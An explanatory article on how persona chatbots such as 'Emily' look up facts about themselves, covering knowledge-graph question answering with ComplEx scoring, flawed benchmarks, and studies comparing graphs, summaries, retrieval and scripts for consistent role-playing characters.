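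A chatbot can still include irrelevant facts in its reply. In *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations* (2025), Park, Han and colleagues asked a chatbot playing Tanjiro Kamado, an anime hero, whether he felt comfortable starting a conversation with someone he was interested in. His profile had no direct answer, so an ordinary RAG system retrieved a passage about his favourite food and how his nostrils flare when he sees it, and the reply mentioned both.

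Park and colleagues' own system has a language model check whether each retrieved passage reveals anything relevant about the character. The passage need not state the answer if the model can infer it, since a character's behaviour may show that he is outgoing even if no sentence says so. If no passage meets this test, the system uses the most similar ones anyway, which could include irrelevant passages.

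Two systems do more to work out what to look up. In *Staying In Character* (2026), the model first reads scenes recalled from the character's point of view, then writes a question about a specific name, object, event or place and uses it to search a separate store of facts. *We Are What We Remember* (2026) has a model interpret the user's intent and select a limited number of memories for the reply. Its instructions prioritize explicit statements, promises and limits on what the character may know over preferences and habits.

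A language model used as a router can handle requests that Emily's two labels don't cover, but it generates its choice as text, so the choice can vary between runs. SAFARI uses a temperature of 0.1 for models without fine-tuning to reduce this variation. *ID-RAG* (2025) instead searches the character's identity graph at every step of the agent's decision-making. This avoids relying on a classifier to recognize personal questions, but each search still has to find the right part of the graph, and the model has to process facts about its identity even when nobody has asked about them.

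## How does knowledge-graph question answering find the answer?

Once the classifier has sent a personal question to the knowledge graph, the program has to find the node that answers it. Emily uses a version of EmbedKGQA, a method that Saxena, Tripathi and Talukdar introduced in *Improving Multi-hop Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs using Knowledge Base Embeddings* (2020). It has four steps:

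1. Find the entity the question is about, known as the topic entity.
2. Convert the question into a vector, which is a list of numbers.
3. Use the topic entity and the question's vector to score every node in the graph as a possible answer.
4. Return the node with the highest score.

### Working out who "you" is

Wang and colleagues find the topic entity by string matching, which compares the words in the question with the names of the nodes. This works for "Tell me Emily's age", but people talking to Emily say "you", and "Which city do you live in?" contains no name to match. Emily can answer "How shall I address you?", so its program must connect "you" with Emily's node, but Wang and colleagues don't explain how.

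A simple rule would be to start the search from Emily's node whenever a question contains no other name. This rule correctly treats "Do you know how old Tom Hanks is?" as a question about Tom Hanks, but it fails on "Do you live in Shenzhen?" because Shenzhen is also a node and the search would start there. Replacing "you" with "Emily" doesn't help, since the question then contains two names. According to *Sequence-to-Sequence Knowledge Graph Completion and Question Answering* (2022), EmbedKGQA can't handle questions about more than one entity, so it couldn't answer "Are you older than Tom Hanks?" whichever node the search started from.

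### Scoring a possible answer

The scores come from ComplEx, a method for predicting missing links in a knowledge graph. For example, a graph may have someone's city of birth but not their country of birth, which is easy to infer. *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* (Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues, 2016) represents every node and relation as a vector of complex numbers. Its best results generally came from vectors of 150 or 200 numbers.

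A complex number such as 0.2 + 0.9i has a real part, 0.2, and an imaginary part, 0.9, which multiplies i, the square root of −1. Its conjugate is the same number with the sign of the imaginary part reversed, 0.2 − 0.9i. For a triple with subject h, relation r and object t, the score is:

Score(h, r, t) = Re(h<sub>1</sub> × r<sub>1</sub> × conj(t<sub>1</sub>) + … + h<sub>d</sub> × r<sub>d</sub> × conj(t<sub>d</sub>))

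Here d is the length of the vectors, "conj" means the conjugate, and "Re" means the real part of the total. The model is trained to give true triples positive scores and false ones negative scores.

Suppose that each vector has just one number. Emily is 1, the relation "city" is i, Shenzhen is i and Paris is −i. Since i × i = −1, the scores are:

- (Emily, city, Shenzhen): 1 × i × (−i) = 1
- (Emily, city, Paris): 1 × i × i = −1

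Users ask questions instead of naming relations, so EmbedKGQA puts the question's vector in the relation's place. RoBERTa converts the question into 768 numbers, and a further network turns those into a complex vector of the right length. If "Whereabouts are you based?" becomes 0.2 + 0.9i, the results are:

- Shenzhen: 1 × (0.2 + 0.9i) × (−i) = 0.9 − 0.2i, a score of 0.9
- Paris: 1 × (0.2 + 0.9i) × i = −0.9 + 0.2i, a score of −0.9

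Emily's own node is also a candidate, but it scores 0.2, so the program returns Shenzhen. The question's vector only has to be close enough to the vector for "city" that Shenzhen scores highest.

The score can depend on direction because the conjugate applies only to the object. Swapping Emily and Shenzhen gives i × i × 1 = −1, so "Shenzhen lives in Emily" gets a different score from "Emily lives in Shenzhen". With ordinary real numbers, the product would be the same in either order. ComplEx can still represent relations that work both ways, such as "is married to", by giving them real numbers.

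This makes a large difference on WordNet, a graph of relations between words. Many of these relations, such as "part of", run in one direction. ComplEx ranked the correct node first 93.6% of the time, compared with 72.8% for DistMult, which uses the same formula with real numbers instead of complex ones.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

The vectors start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The graph contains only true triples, so Trouillon and colleagues make false ones by replacing the subject or object at random, for example changing (Emily, city, Shenzhen) to (Emily, city, Paris). The loss for each triple is:

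Loss = log(1 + e<sup>−y × score</sup>)

The value of y is 1 for a true triple and −1 for a false one. If the Paris triple scores 1, the loss is 1.31, and if it scores −1, the loss is 0.31. Using more false triples raised hits@1 on a subset of Freebase, a large graph of general knowledge, from 59.9% with at most 10 false triples for each true one to 64.8% with 100.

A second round of training teaches the program to turn questions into useful vectors. For each training question, Saxena and colleagues score every node and convert each score separately into a probability. The target is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other node.

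Wang and colleagues instead turn the scores into a single probability distribution over all the nodes. They compare it with the correct distribution using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Divergence = sum over all nodes of P(node) × log(P(node) ÷ Q(node))

P is a node's correct probability and Q is its predicted probability. Nodes with a P of zero add nothing to the sum. If Shenzhen is the only correct answer, its P is 1 and the divergence is −log Q(Shenzhen). If the only candidates are Shenzhen and Paris, with scores of 0.9 and −0.9, softmax converts those scores into probabilities and gives a Q(Shenzhen) of 0.86, so the divergence is 0.15.

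But Emily's graph has 59,672 nodes. If all the other nodes scored −0.9, Shenzhen would get a probability of only about 0.0001. To reach a probability of one half, it would have to score about 11 points more than each of the others, so training has to separate the scores much further than in this small example.

### Answers several links away

Some questions require several hops, or links in the graph. Suppose Emily's graph also contains (Shenzhen, country, China), where "country" is i and China is −1. This triple scores i × i × (−1) = 1. "Which country is your city in?" requires two hops, from Emily to Shenzhen and from Shenzhen to China. If the question's vector is i × i, or −1, China scores 1 × (−1) × (−1) = 1. The program finds China in a single calculation, without looking up Shenzhen.

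Saxena and colleagues tested EmbedKGQA on MetaQA, a collection of 407,513 questions about films. Its graph has 43,234 entities, 134,741 triples and nine relations, according to *Efficient Multi-Hop Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (2025). Finding an actor's co-stars takes two hops, one from the actor to a film and one from the film to its other actors. The training data gives the answers to each question but not the links that lead to them, so the program has to learn which combination of links each question needs.

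The researchers also removed about half of the triples at random to test the method on an incomplete graph. The table gives hits@1 scores as percentages. PullNet is an earlier method that extracts a small part of the graph around the topic entity and looks for the answer there.

| Method | Triples in the graph | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbedKGQA | All | 97.5 | 98.8 | 94.8 |
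| PullNet | All | 97.0 | 99.9 | 91.4 |
| EmbedKGQA | Half | 83.9 | 91.8 | 70.3 |
| PullNet | Half | 65.1 | 52.1 | 59.7 |
| PullNet with added text | Half | 92.4 | 90.4 | 85.2 |

On the complete graph, the two methods perform about equally well. With half of the triples removed, PullNet often can't reach the answer, while EmbedKGQA can still score it. But giving PullNet text about the films made up for most of the missing links, and PullNet then did better than EmbedKGQA on one-hop and three-hop questions.

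In *Theseus in the Graph*, Hernandez, Garcia and colleagues (2026) got much lower scores for EmbedKGQA than those originally reported. On the complete graph, it scored 73.9%, 78.3% and 69.8% for one, two and three hops. They couldn't repeat the original experiment exactly because its prepared data was no longer available. They also trained a single model on all three kinds of question and used a different embedding method. Given these differences, their results suggest that the method is sensitive to how researchers set it up, not that the original scores were wrong.

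According to a table in *UniKGQA* (2022), MetaQA's roughly 96,000 one-hop training questions come from only 161 templates. Emily's training questions also began as templates, so high scores on either set are weak evidence that a system can answer questions users word in their own way.

### A method that always has an answer

To test how well EmbedKGQA could predict missing facts, Saxena and colleagues took a set of one-hop questions and removed every triple that directly answered one of them. They also removed rewordings of those questions from the training data. EmbedKGQA gave the correct answer 29.9% of the time. ComplEx was correct 20.1% of the time, even though it was given the correct relation instead of a question.

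That is impressive for a film database with gaps, but a drawback for a persona. About 70% of the guesses were wrong, and a user couldn't tell a guess from a stored fact. If someone asks Emily for its sister's name, the program will return whichever of the 59,672 nodes has the highest score.

A minimum score would let the program decline to answer. Suppose the question about the sister becomes 0.1 + 0.2i. Shenzhen scores 0.2 and Paris −0.2, so without a threshold the program could answer "Shenzhen". With a threshold of 0.5, it would return nothing for that question, but it would still answer "Shenzhen", which scores 0.9, to the question about where Emily is based.

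Choosing the threshold is harder for Emily than for the original EmbedKGQA. Saxena and colleagues' loss pushes correct answers above zero and wrong ones below it, so zero is a natural starting point. If Wang and colleagues' program uses softmax, adding the same number to every score leaves the divergence unchanged, so a score of zero has no fixed meaning. Emily's developers could set a threshold on the probabilities instead, but they would need to test it on questions with no answer in the graph. The templates don't produce such questions, because each training question comes from a stored triple.

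### Does a small persona need embeddings?

Emily's persona has eight facts, and a few dozen would be enough for most characters. With so few facts, a much simpler method is to have a classifier choose an attribute and then read the value from a table. For "Whereabouts are you based?", the classifier would choose "city" and the program would return "Shenzhen". Saxena and colleagues mention earlier systems that treated relations as labels in this way, and note that the approach is hard to extend to questions that take several hops.

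Exact lookup can't return Paris, because Paris isn't in Emily's table, but it can still choose the wrong attribute and answer "China", her listed country of birth. Qian and colleagues' profile detector often made this kind of mistake, though an embedding method can also misinterpret a question. Exact lookup can more easily return no answer, since "none of these" can be one of the classifier's labels.

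EmbedKGQA itself does something similar when the graph is large. Saxena and colleagues used a part of Freebase with 1.8 million entities for WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP), a set of 4,737 questions. They added a step that compares the question directly with each relation and favours answers whose path from the topic entity uses matching relations. Without this step, hits@1 fell from 66.6% to 48.1%.

Limiting the candidates to nodes within two hops of the topic entity raised the score from 66.6% to 72.5% on the complete graph, but lowered it from 53.2% to 51.8% when half of the triples were missing. A persona has no such accidental gaps, since its makers decide what it contains. Limiting the candidates to nodes one hop from Emily would leave seven, counting "Privacy" once because it is the value for both birthday and gender.

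Embeddings are more useful for the celebrities in Emily's graph, because there are thousands of them and some facts are probably missing. For the persona alone, exact lookup is simpler and probably at least as accurate. A two-hop question, such as the one about the country Emily's city is in, would require either another table entry or a second lookup.

### Language models that search the graph

Most recent systems use a language model to search the graph, in one of two ways. The model can write a query in a formal language such as SPARQL, which a database runs. For Emily's city, a simplified query would be `SELECT ?x WHERE { Emily city ?x }`, where `?x` stands for the unknown value. If the graph has no such triple, the query returns nothing, so the program doesn't need a threshold to avoid guessing. However, a longer query can fail if a single link is missing or if it uses a relation name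 that isn't in the graph.

Alternatively, the model can walk through the graph, looking at each node's links before choosing where to go next. Sun, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Search-on-Graph-R1*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to do this with a search tool that lists a node's neighbours. To find the capital of the state whose major export is apple trees, the model goes from "Apple Tree" to Washington and then to Olympia. If it reaches its turn limit, it returns an empty answer.

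To produce training examples, a much larger model was given the correct query for each question and used the search tool to carry out the same steps. The smaller model was trained to imitate these searches, then trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and gave a slightly higher reward for shorter searches.

The table compares the result with those of other systems on WebQSP and on ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), a harder set based on WebQSP. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly. ChatKBQA writes queries. The DeepSeek figures come from *GraphWalker* (2026), which used a different search program.

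| System | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B without a graph, best prompt | 62.2 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the search tool, untrained | 49–51 | 32–35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the search tool, trained | 91.7 | 88.7 |
| ChatKBQA (Llama-2-13B) | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 walking the graph, untrained | 76.7 | 69.8 |

The untrained Llama model did worse with the graph than without it, so the graph helped only after the model learned to search it. Sun and colleagues also gave the model the topic entities in advance, as is usual in these tests. They expect lower scores if the model has to find the entities itself, as a chatbot would have to do whenever a user said "you".

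Searching also takes time and money. The trained model averaged 2.28 searches for each WebQSP question it answered correctly and 4.80 for each CWQ question. *RouterKGQA* (2026) combines a small specialised model with a general one that repairs failed searches. This cost less than a quarter as much as using the general model for every question.

### Mistakes in the benchmarks

Many of these tests' official answers are wrong. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 benchmarks and judged only 57% of the answers correct on average. The figure was 52% for WebQSP, 49.3% for CWQ and no more than 25% for MetaQA, though they checked only 60 MetaQA questions. For example, WebQSP gives "2005" as the answer to a question about where Andy Murray started playing tennis.

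A system can score above 90% on WebQSP despite errors in its official answers. Some of those answers are incomplete rather than false, so a system can match them without giving a false answer. Systems trained on WebQSP questions may also learn to reproduce its mistakes. Other errors lower scores. For example, the official answer for the name of Australia's currency is "AUD", so a program that requires an exact match would mark "Australian dollar" wrong.

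To avoid these problems, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built a new set of 10,787 questions and checked the answers against Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. They judged 96.3% of a sample correct. When they accepted different wordings of the right answer, GPT-4o answered 54.2% of the test questions correctly from memory and 60.2% with the best graph-searching method they tried. Given the relevant facts directly, it answered 84.9% correctly, so most of its earlier errors came from missing facts.

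Newer models still do poorly on long searches. In *Wikidata Search Traces* (2026), gpt-6-luna answered 9 of 50 multi-hop questions correctly when it explored the graph as an ordinary agent. It answered 19 correctly when a program managed the search results to keep them from flooding its input. It reached the entity it was looking for in 35 cases, so reaching the entity did not always lead to a correct answer.

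A persona avoids most of this difficulty because it is small. Emily's eight facts would fit in a few lines of a prompt, so a program could give a language model all of them without searching the graph. When Hernandez and colleagues gave three small language models the exact path to the answer, the models answered between 90.9% and 99.7% of single-answer questions correctly.

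## Does looking facts up make a chatbot more consistent?

In most tests, a chatbot answers many more personal questions correctly when it can use stored facts. Results differ on whether a knowledge graph or ordinary text is the better store. Hardly any tests include the same question twice, so they measure accuracy better than consistency.

### Emily's own test

Emily's KGQA module ranked the right node first for 97.78% of 20,000 test questions (hits@1). The right node came second or third for another 1.2%, but users see only the top answer. The classifier also has to label the question correctly, which it does for 99.5% of messages. If the classifier and the module make mistakes independently, Emily answers 0.995 × 0.9778, or about 97.3%, of personal questions correctly. At that rate, a user who asked ten personal questions would get ten correct answers about 76% of the time.

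That estimate is probably too high for real users. Wang and colleagues made the test questions from the same templates as the training questions, so many of them must have looked like training questions with a different name filled in.

The score also mostly concerns celebrities. Only 8 of the graph's 187,116 triples are about Emily, so if the 20,000 questions were spread evenly over the triples, fewer than one would be about Emily. The sampling may have included a few more, but a version that got them all wrong could still have scored nearly as well. The only direct evidence about the persona is the list of nine ways to ask for Emily's name, all with the same answer.

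Wang and colleagues also compared Emily with Blender and PLATO-2, another leading chatbot of the time, on emotional conversation. They took 100 dialogues from a collection about emotional situations and automatically scored the replies for fluency and fit with the context. One person then rated replies from Emily and Blender out of 5. Emily scored lower than Blender on empathy (3.93 to 3.96) and fluency (4.72 to 4.84) but higher on relevance (4.23 to 3.99). Emily's generator handles this kind of message, so the comparison doesn't test the knowledge graph.

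The results show that the lookup is accurate on template questions, but not that it is more accurate than generation. A useful test, which was not run, would have asked Emily and a generator with Emily's eight facts in its prompt the same personal questions.

### Triples, a summary, retrieval or a script

Pal and Traum (2025), in *Beyond Simple Personas*, made a more direct comparison, using virtual characters that museum visitors had talked to. Sgt Blackwell, a sarcastic soldier, appeared at the Cooper-Hewitt National Design Museum in New York in 2006 and 2007. Ada and Grace are twin guides at the Boston Museum of Science. Developers had matched visitors' spoken questions with suitable answers from each script. Blackwell's script has 96 different answers and the twins' has 136, far more detail than a five-sentence PersonaChat profile.

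Pal and Traum used 397 test questions for Blackwell and 192 for the twins to compare four methods:

- Triples: a language model converts the questions and answers into triples, and a program puts all of them in the prompt of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.
- Summary: a language model condenses the same material into a written description, which goes in GPT-4o's prompt.
- RAG: a program finds the three earlier questions closest in meaning to the new one, and gives GPT-4o those questions with their answers.
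- Script: NPCEditor, the program that ran the characters in the museums, picks the most suitable answer from the script and returns it word for word.

Lynx, a model designed to detect unsupported statements, scored each reply from 0 to 1 for factual support by comparing it with everything the character says in the script. Google's Gemini rated the replies out of 5 for relevance to the question and for how well they matched the character's style and personality. Length is in text characters and time in seconds.

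| Character | Method | Factual support | Relevance | Style | Reply length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | Triples | 0.732 | 4.53 | 3.65 | 204 | 4.30 |
| Blackwell | Summary | 0.536 | 4.46 | 3.85 | 252 | 4.12 |
| Blackwell | RAG | 0.363 | 4.35 | 3.94 | 342 | 1.85 |
| Blackwell | Script | – | 3.46 | 4.18 | – | 0.01 |
| Twins | Triples | 0.869 | 4.67 | 3.85 | 220 | 8.49 |
| Twins | Summary | 0.813 | 4.53 | 3.98 | 430 | 8.64 |
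| Twins | RAG | 0.772 | 4.41 | 4.00 | 489 | 2.99 |
| Twins | Script | – | 3.29 | 4.04 | – | 0.01 |

Triples gave the best factual support for both sets of characters. Blackwell's triples and summary made prompts of about the same length (2,182 and 2,080 tokens), so the advantage didn't come from supplying more text. A summary can leave facts out. For example, the script describes Norman Cahners as a Boston publisher who supported the museum. When a visitor asked who he was, the version with triples answered correctly, but the version with the summary had no information about him.

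RAG did much worse for Blackwell than for the twins. One possible reason is that Blackwell's 1,451 training questions share only 96 answers. The three most similar questions may often have had the same answer. GPT-4o would then have had very little material to work from and could have made up much of its reply.

Although the triples form a knowledge graph, no program searched it. Every triple went into every prompt, so the result favours giving a model all its facts over looking some of them up. The drawback is that replies start more slowly. With triples, GPT-4o took 3.75 seconds to begin a reply as Blackwell and 7.85 seconds as the twins, which is a long silence in a spoken conversation. With RAG, it took half a second or less. Emily's eight facts would add only a few dozen tokens to a prompt, so the delay would hardly matter.

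Wang and colleagues grounded the persona of their chatbot, Emily, in a knowledge graph, and their paper's title includes the phrase "Knowledge Graph-based Persona." Pal and Traum write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first work to propose this, but it came four years later.

### A supported reply can still be wrong

A reply can score well for factual support by saying very little. In both tests, the method with the shortest replies scored best for factual support, and the method with the longest scored worst. Each extra sentence gives the chatbot another chance to invent something, so some of the triples' advantage may come from shorter replies.

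The answers to "who is older?" show what the score can miss. In the twins' script, Grace's program finished twenty minutes before Ada's, and they joke about the difference. NPCEditor returned that exchange in full. With RAG, Grace correctly said she was twenty minutes older. With the summary, the twins agreed that neither could claim to be older. With triples, Ada apologized and said she did not have that information.

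Pal and Traum think the joke was lost when a language model converted the script into triples. A person writing the triples by hand could have stored (Grace, older than, Ada). Ada's apology doesn't answer the question, but it makes no false claim about the twins' ages, so Lynx probably didn't lower its score much. RAG would have scored higher than the triples on this question in a test of accuracy.

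At other times it is right to avoid the question. Blackwell gives no opinion on Thanksgiving in the script. When a visitor asked him whether he liked it, the version with triples told the visitor to talk to the PAO (the army's public affairs officer), one of his stock replies. With the summary, he invented a reflection on "the people I've lost", and with RAG he invented praise for the food.

NPCEditor has no factual support score because it can only return lines from the script. It can still pick a line that answers a different question, which explains its low relevance, but its replies keep the character's jokes. When asked about his favourite music, the scripted Blackwell lists Johnny Cash and Bob Dylan and adds that Dylan is practically a communist. The versions with triples and RAG give the same two names without the remark.

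Other language models assigned all these scores. Each test question was asked on its own, so nobody checked whether Blackwell would name the same musicians if asked again later.

### Plain text beats one graph

Park and colleagues measured accuracy. They wrote 30 questions about each of 15 fictional characters, mostly from anime, whose profiles average about 65,000 characters of text. A language model judged whether each reply contained the right answer. The table gives the percentage of the 450 questions that each of three models answered correctly.

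| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 (27B) | Qwen3 (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 49.56 | 27.56 | 18.89 |
| Plain text retrieval | 91.33 | 86.44 | 78.44 |
| LightRAG (graph) | 48.00 | 69.56 | 68.67 |
| CRAG (with web search) | 70.00 | 57.78 | 28.67 |
| AMADEUS | 92.67 | 88.00 | 78.89 |

AMADEUS, Park and colleagues' own system, splits the profile into longer, overlapping passages and labels each with the headings above it, so the label on a passage about a fight shows which part of the story it comes from. It then filters the retrieved passages for relevance. This added little on these questions, with AMADEUS getting 417 right using GPT-4.1, compared with 411 for plain retrieval.

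Retrieval itself produced a very large gain, but only compared with a model that had no profile. GPT-4.1 could answer half the questions without one because the characters are famous. The gain on the other half shows the benefit of having the facts, which is not quite the same as the benefit of looking them up. To separate the two, Park and colleagues would have needed to test a version with the whole profile in the prompt. They avoided this because long prompts are expensive and models can handle them poorly.

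Searching the web was less reliable than searching the profile. CRAG answered only 6 of the 30 questions about one character, Nina Iseri. The web would be an even worse source for a newly invented chatbot, since a search for "Emily" would mostly find other people.

LightRAG uses a language model to turn the text into a graph, then retrieves part of the graph for each question. GPT-4.1 answered 216 questions correctly with LightRAG, seven fewer than with no retrieval, but Gemma and Qwen did far better with it than without it. The method can therefore supply many of the answers. Park and colleagues conclude that graphs are unsuitable for role-playing because they are expensive to build, difficult to update and prone to confusing names, but confusion over names doesn't explain why only GPT-4.1 failed to benefit.

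Another result from Park and colleagues suggests a fault in the set-up. They gave the fifteen characters a Big Five personality questionnaire and compared the resulting profiles with ones that thousands of people had voted for. Each profile has five letters with two options each, so guessing should get about half of the 75 letters right. LightRAG got 26 right. It got the curiosity letter wrong for all fifteen characters, which would happen by guessing about once in 33,000 attempts. A method that merely lacked information should have got some of them right, so part of the scoring may have been reversed.

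### A graph that beats plain text

In *RoleRAG*, Wang, Leung and Shen (2025) came to the opposite conclusion using a graph designed for role-playing. A language model extracts people, places and other entities, and the relations between them, from books and encyclopedia articles. The same person often appears under several names, such as Anakin Skywalker, Darth Vader and Lord Vader in *Star Wars*. If each name has its own node, a search that starts from one misses the facts attached to the others.

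To merge the duplicates, RoleRAG finds the entities most similar to each new one and uses a language model to check whether any of them match it. It links the matches and merges each linked group into one entity with a single name. Comparing each entity only with its closest neighbours avoids checking every possible pair.

When a user asks a question, a language model imagines what an answer might involve and lists the relevant entities. What happens next depends on the entity:

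- If the character couldn't know about it, the program tells the model so. An ancient Chinese philosopher should not discuss Apollo 11.
- If it is specific, such as a person or event, the program retrieves the closest matches and their links to the character.
- If it is general, such as hobbies, the program retrieves suitable nodes one link away from the character.

Wang, Leung and Shen tested six models. The table gives results for two of them playing seven *Harry Potter* characters, who each answered 20 questions. GPT-4o scored the replies for how much of the character's knowledge and traits they showed (higher is better) and how much they invented (lower is better), and people corrected the scores. GraphRAG is an earlier graph method that doesn't merge names in this way.

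| Method | Llama 3.1 (8B), knowledge | Llama 3.1 (8B), invention | GPT-4o mini, knowledge | GPT-4o mini, invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 7.58 | 2.20 | 7.64 | 2.12 |
| Plain text retrieval | 7.49 | 3.21 | 8.49 | 1.75 |
| Short written profile | 7.06 | 3.66 | 8.22 | 2.02 |
| GraphRAG | 7.37 | 2.83 | 8.73 | 1.78 |
| RoleRAG | 7.75 | 2.35 | 8.82 | 1.57 |

With GPT-4o mini, every method scored better than adding no text, and RoleRAG was best by a small margin. The differences may look smaller than they are, because GPT-4o tended to give a score of 8 or 9 to any reply without a serious mistake. Llama made more things up with every method, even RoleRAG. Wang, Leung and Shen observed that smaller models made less use of retrieved facts, and they saw many cases in which a model contradicted facts it had just received.

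Retrieval helped most with minor characters. RoleRAG raised the average knowledge score by 0.34 for Harry Potter and by 1.26 for Padma Patil, who appears much less often. Harry's invention score, where lower is better, worsened slightly from 1.69 to 1.97, while Padma's improved from 2.21 to 1.34. Models can already produce many facts about Harry without retrieval, but not the details of a newly written persona, so tests on famous characters may understate how much a new chatbot would gain. *ACTOR* (2026), a study of literary role-playing, confirms that fame helps, since all the models it tested did better when they had the book's title and the characters' names.

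### Why the graphs performed so differently

Some of the disagreement comes from how the graph was built. Wang, Leung and Shen switched off parts of RoleRAG and tested GPT-4o mini on 357 questions for five Chinese historical and fictional characters. With neither merged names nor its own search method, RoleRAG scored 6.01 for knowledge and 4.13 for invention (lower is better), about the same as plain text retrieval (5.99 and 3.93). Merging duplicate names alone improved the scores to 6.43 and 3.41, and adding the search method improved them to 6.99 and 2.70. A carelessly built graph may therefore be no better than plain text. Emily's makers wrote its eight facts by hand, so its persona has no duplicate names to merge.

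The length and type of the source material matter too. An age or a home town such as Shenzhen loses almost nothing as a triple, but a sequence of events or a joke doesn't fit neatly into one. Converting a novel into triples loses some of the context that plain passages preserve, and the same can happen with even a short exchange, as in the twins' script. Plain text retrieval therefore had an advantage with Park and colleagues' long profiles.

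How a study scores answers can also reverse a ranking. In the museum study, a polite non-answer probably counted as well supported, while Park and colleagues would have marked it wrong. If LightRAG made GPT-4.1 more cautious, the model's accuracy would fall even if it invented less. Park and colleagues mention uninformative replies but give no invention score for LightRAG, so there is no way to tell whether this happened.

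Pal and Traum's graph also needed no retrieval, so a failed search could not make their model miss a fact. *ID-RAG* tests the effect of retrieval more directly. In it, language models play Alice and Bob, two candidates for mayor in a simulated town. Their graphs are about the size of a chatbot's persona, with 16 triples for Alice and 15 for Bob. One version of each candidate worked out its identity from its accumulated memories, another had the whole graph in its prompt, and a third retrieved part of the graph before each action.

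At the end of the simulation, retrieval raised GPT-4o mini's score on a 20-question identity quiz from 0.51 to 0.58 for Alice and from 0.52 to 0.60 for Bob. These gains are small given that the candidates with retrieval could search their graphs during the quiz. The scoring method may partly explain this. It measured how similar each answer was in meaning to the correct one, which can lower the score of a correct answer worded differently and give some credit to a wrong one.

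Alice acted more in line with her identity when given the whole graph than when retrieving part of it. With GPT-4o, the whole graph also cut simulation time by 41% compared with no graph, while retrieval cut it by 19%. GPT-4o mini instead finished fastest with retrieval, taking 218 minutes, compared with 409 with the whole graph and 524 without a graph. The longer times were apparently due to characters getting stuck in repetitive conversations. *ID-RAG* suggests that the full graph overwhelmed the weaker model. But 16 triples is not much text, and each figure is an average of only four runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

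Neither study gives much reason to retrieve only part of the graph for a persona of this size, when all of it fits in the prompt. Retrieval makes more sense for Emily's thousands of celebrities or a character with a 65,000-character profile.

### The same model with and without retrieval

*Staying In Character* provides the largest recent comparison, with 4,386 multiple-choice questions about characters in eight novels, including *Dracula* and *Treasure Island*. Every method used the same model, gpt-5-mini. In 2,442 questions, the character could know the answer and should give it. In the other 1,944, the answer is in the book but the character couldn't know it, so the correct choice is "I cannot answer this from my own knowledge". In a Sherlock Holmes story, for example, Inspector Lestrade should not confirm a deduction that Holmes made when Lestrade wasn't there.

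The table gives the percentage of correct choices for each kind of question. With five options, guessing would score 20%.

| Method | Character could know | Character couldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 36.4 | 38.2 |
| Plain text retrieval | 63.8 | 10.0 |
| HippoRAG (graph) | 65.4 | 11.3 |
| ReverieMem | 68.1 | 81.2 |
| ReverieMem, ignoring who knows what | 55.0 | 49.8 |
| ReverieMem, facts without scenes | 79.6 | 47.0 |

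Retrieval greatly improved the model's memory of what a character knew, and it made almost no difference whether the facts came from plain text or a graph. But both methods also made the characters less accurate, because they searched the whole book and led characters to reveal things they shouldn't know.

*Staying In Character* introduces ReverieMem, a system that stores each character's memories of scenes alongside a graph of facts. Each fact has a label listing the characters who could know it, and the search returns only facts available to the speaking character. When the researchers removed this restriction, the model did worse on both kinds of question. The restriction apparently made the right fact easier to find, as well as hiding the wrong ones.

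The 81.2% needs a caveat because the same kind of label determined which questions a character should refuse, so ReverieMem had information about the correct answers that the other methods lacked. The researchers also checked the labels themselves instead of using independent annotators. The comparison between the profile and ordinary retrieval doesn't have this problem.

ReverieMem did best on facts the character could know (79.6%) when it had the graph but no memories of scenes. This fits the idea that short, separate facts suit a graph, even when they come from a long novel. Emily's persona needs no labels because everything in it is about Emily, but a game in which several characters share one graph would need them.

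An older study, *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play* (2024), shows a smaller benefit. Removing retrieved text from the prompt lowered the score for supported facts from 0.72 to 0.58, and removing the character's profile lowered it to 0.64. In *ACTOR*, retrieved long-term memories made almost no difference. Removing them from the input changed the accuracy of two models by at most half a percentage point and slightly raised that of a third, while removing the character's profile hurt all three. Its tests were about personality and behaviour, which probably depend less on any particular stored fact.

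None of this shows how often a chatbot would contradict itself. Kim and colleagues repeated questions in their interrogation, but they compared different personas and models, not the same persona with and without lookup. The closest to a direct test is still a 2017 experiment by Qian and colleagues, in which a chatbot with a stored profile answered repeated questions far more consistently than an ordinary generator did. Today's generators would be much more consistent than that one even without a stored profile.

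### Returning an answer or rewriting it

Chatbots look facts up in two ways, which carry different risks. Emily and NPCEditor return what they find word for word, while the other methods use a language model to write the reply.

If Emily's module finds the right node, the user sees "Shenzhen", but a language model that receives the same fact may still write something else. Suppose the right fact reaches the model 97.3% of the time and the model states it correctly 99% of the time. The user then gets the right answer about 96.3% of the time. If the model states it correctly only 90% of the time, as a small one might, the figure falls to 87.6%. Wang, Leung and Shen observed that models often contradict retrieved facts, so this loss does occur in practice, though newer models are probably much better at repeating a home town.

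A model that rewrites a retrieved answer can also add to it, which can't happen when the system returns the answer as written. The RAG version of Grace correctly said that she was twenty minutes older. If she had gone on to describe those twenty minutes, she would probably have invented the details.

The stored text also has to be about the right person. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) examines a system that retrieves stories to make a chatbot's replies more interesting. For a persona in the third grade who likes Disney World and Mickey Mouse, the system retrieved a story that mentioned both, but the narrator was an adult with a job. If the chatbot borrows from that story, it may talk about work while playing a child, a contradiction the generator might not have produced without retrieval.

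Digitizing old documents can introduce errors into the facts a chatbot looks up. A museum kiosk called Talk to TR lets visitors question a simulated Theodore Roosevelt, and a language model writes new replies based on his archive. *The Living Library* (2026), which describes the kiosk, notes that mistakes in converting scanned pages and handwriting to text carry over into any index built from that text. A model that faithfully repeated a misread date would give the wrong answer every time someone asked about it.

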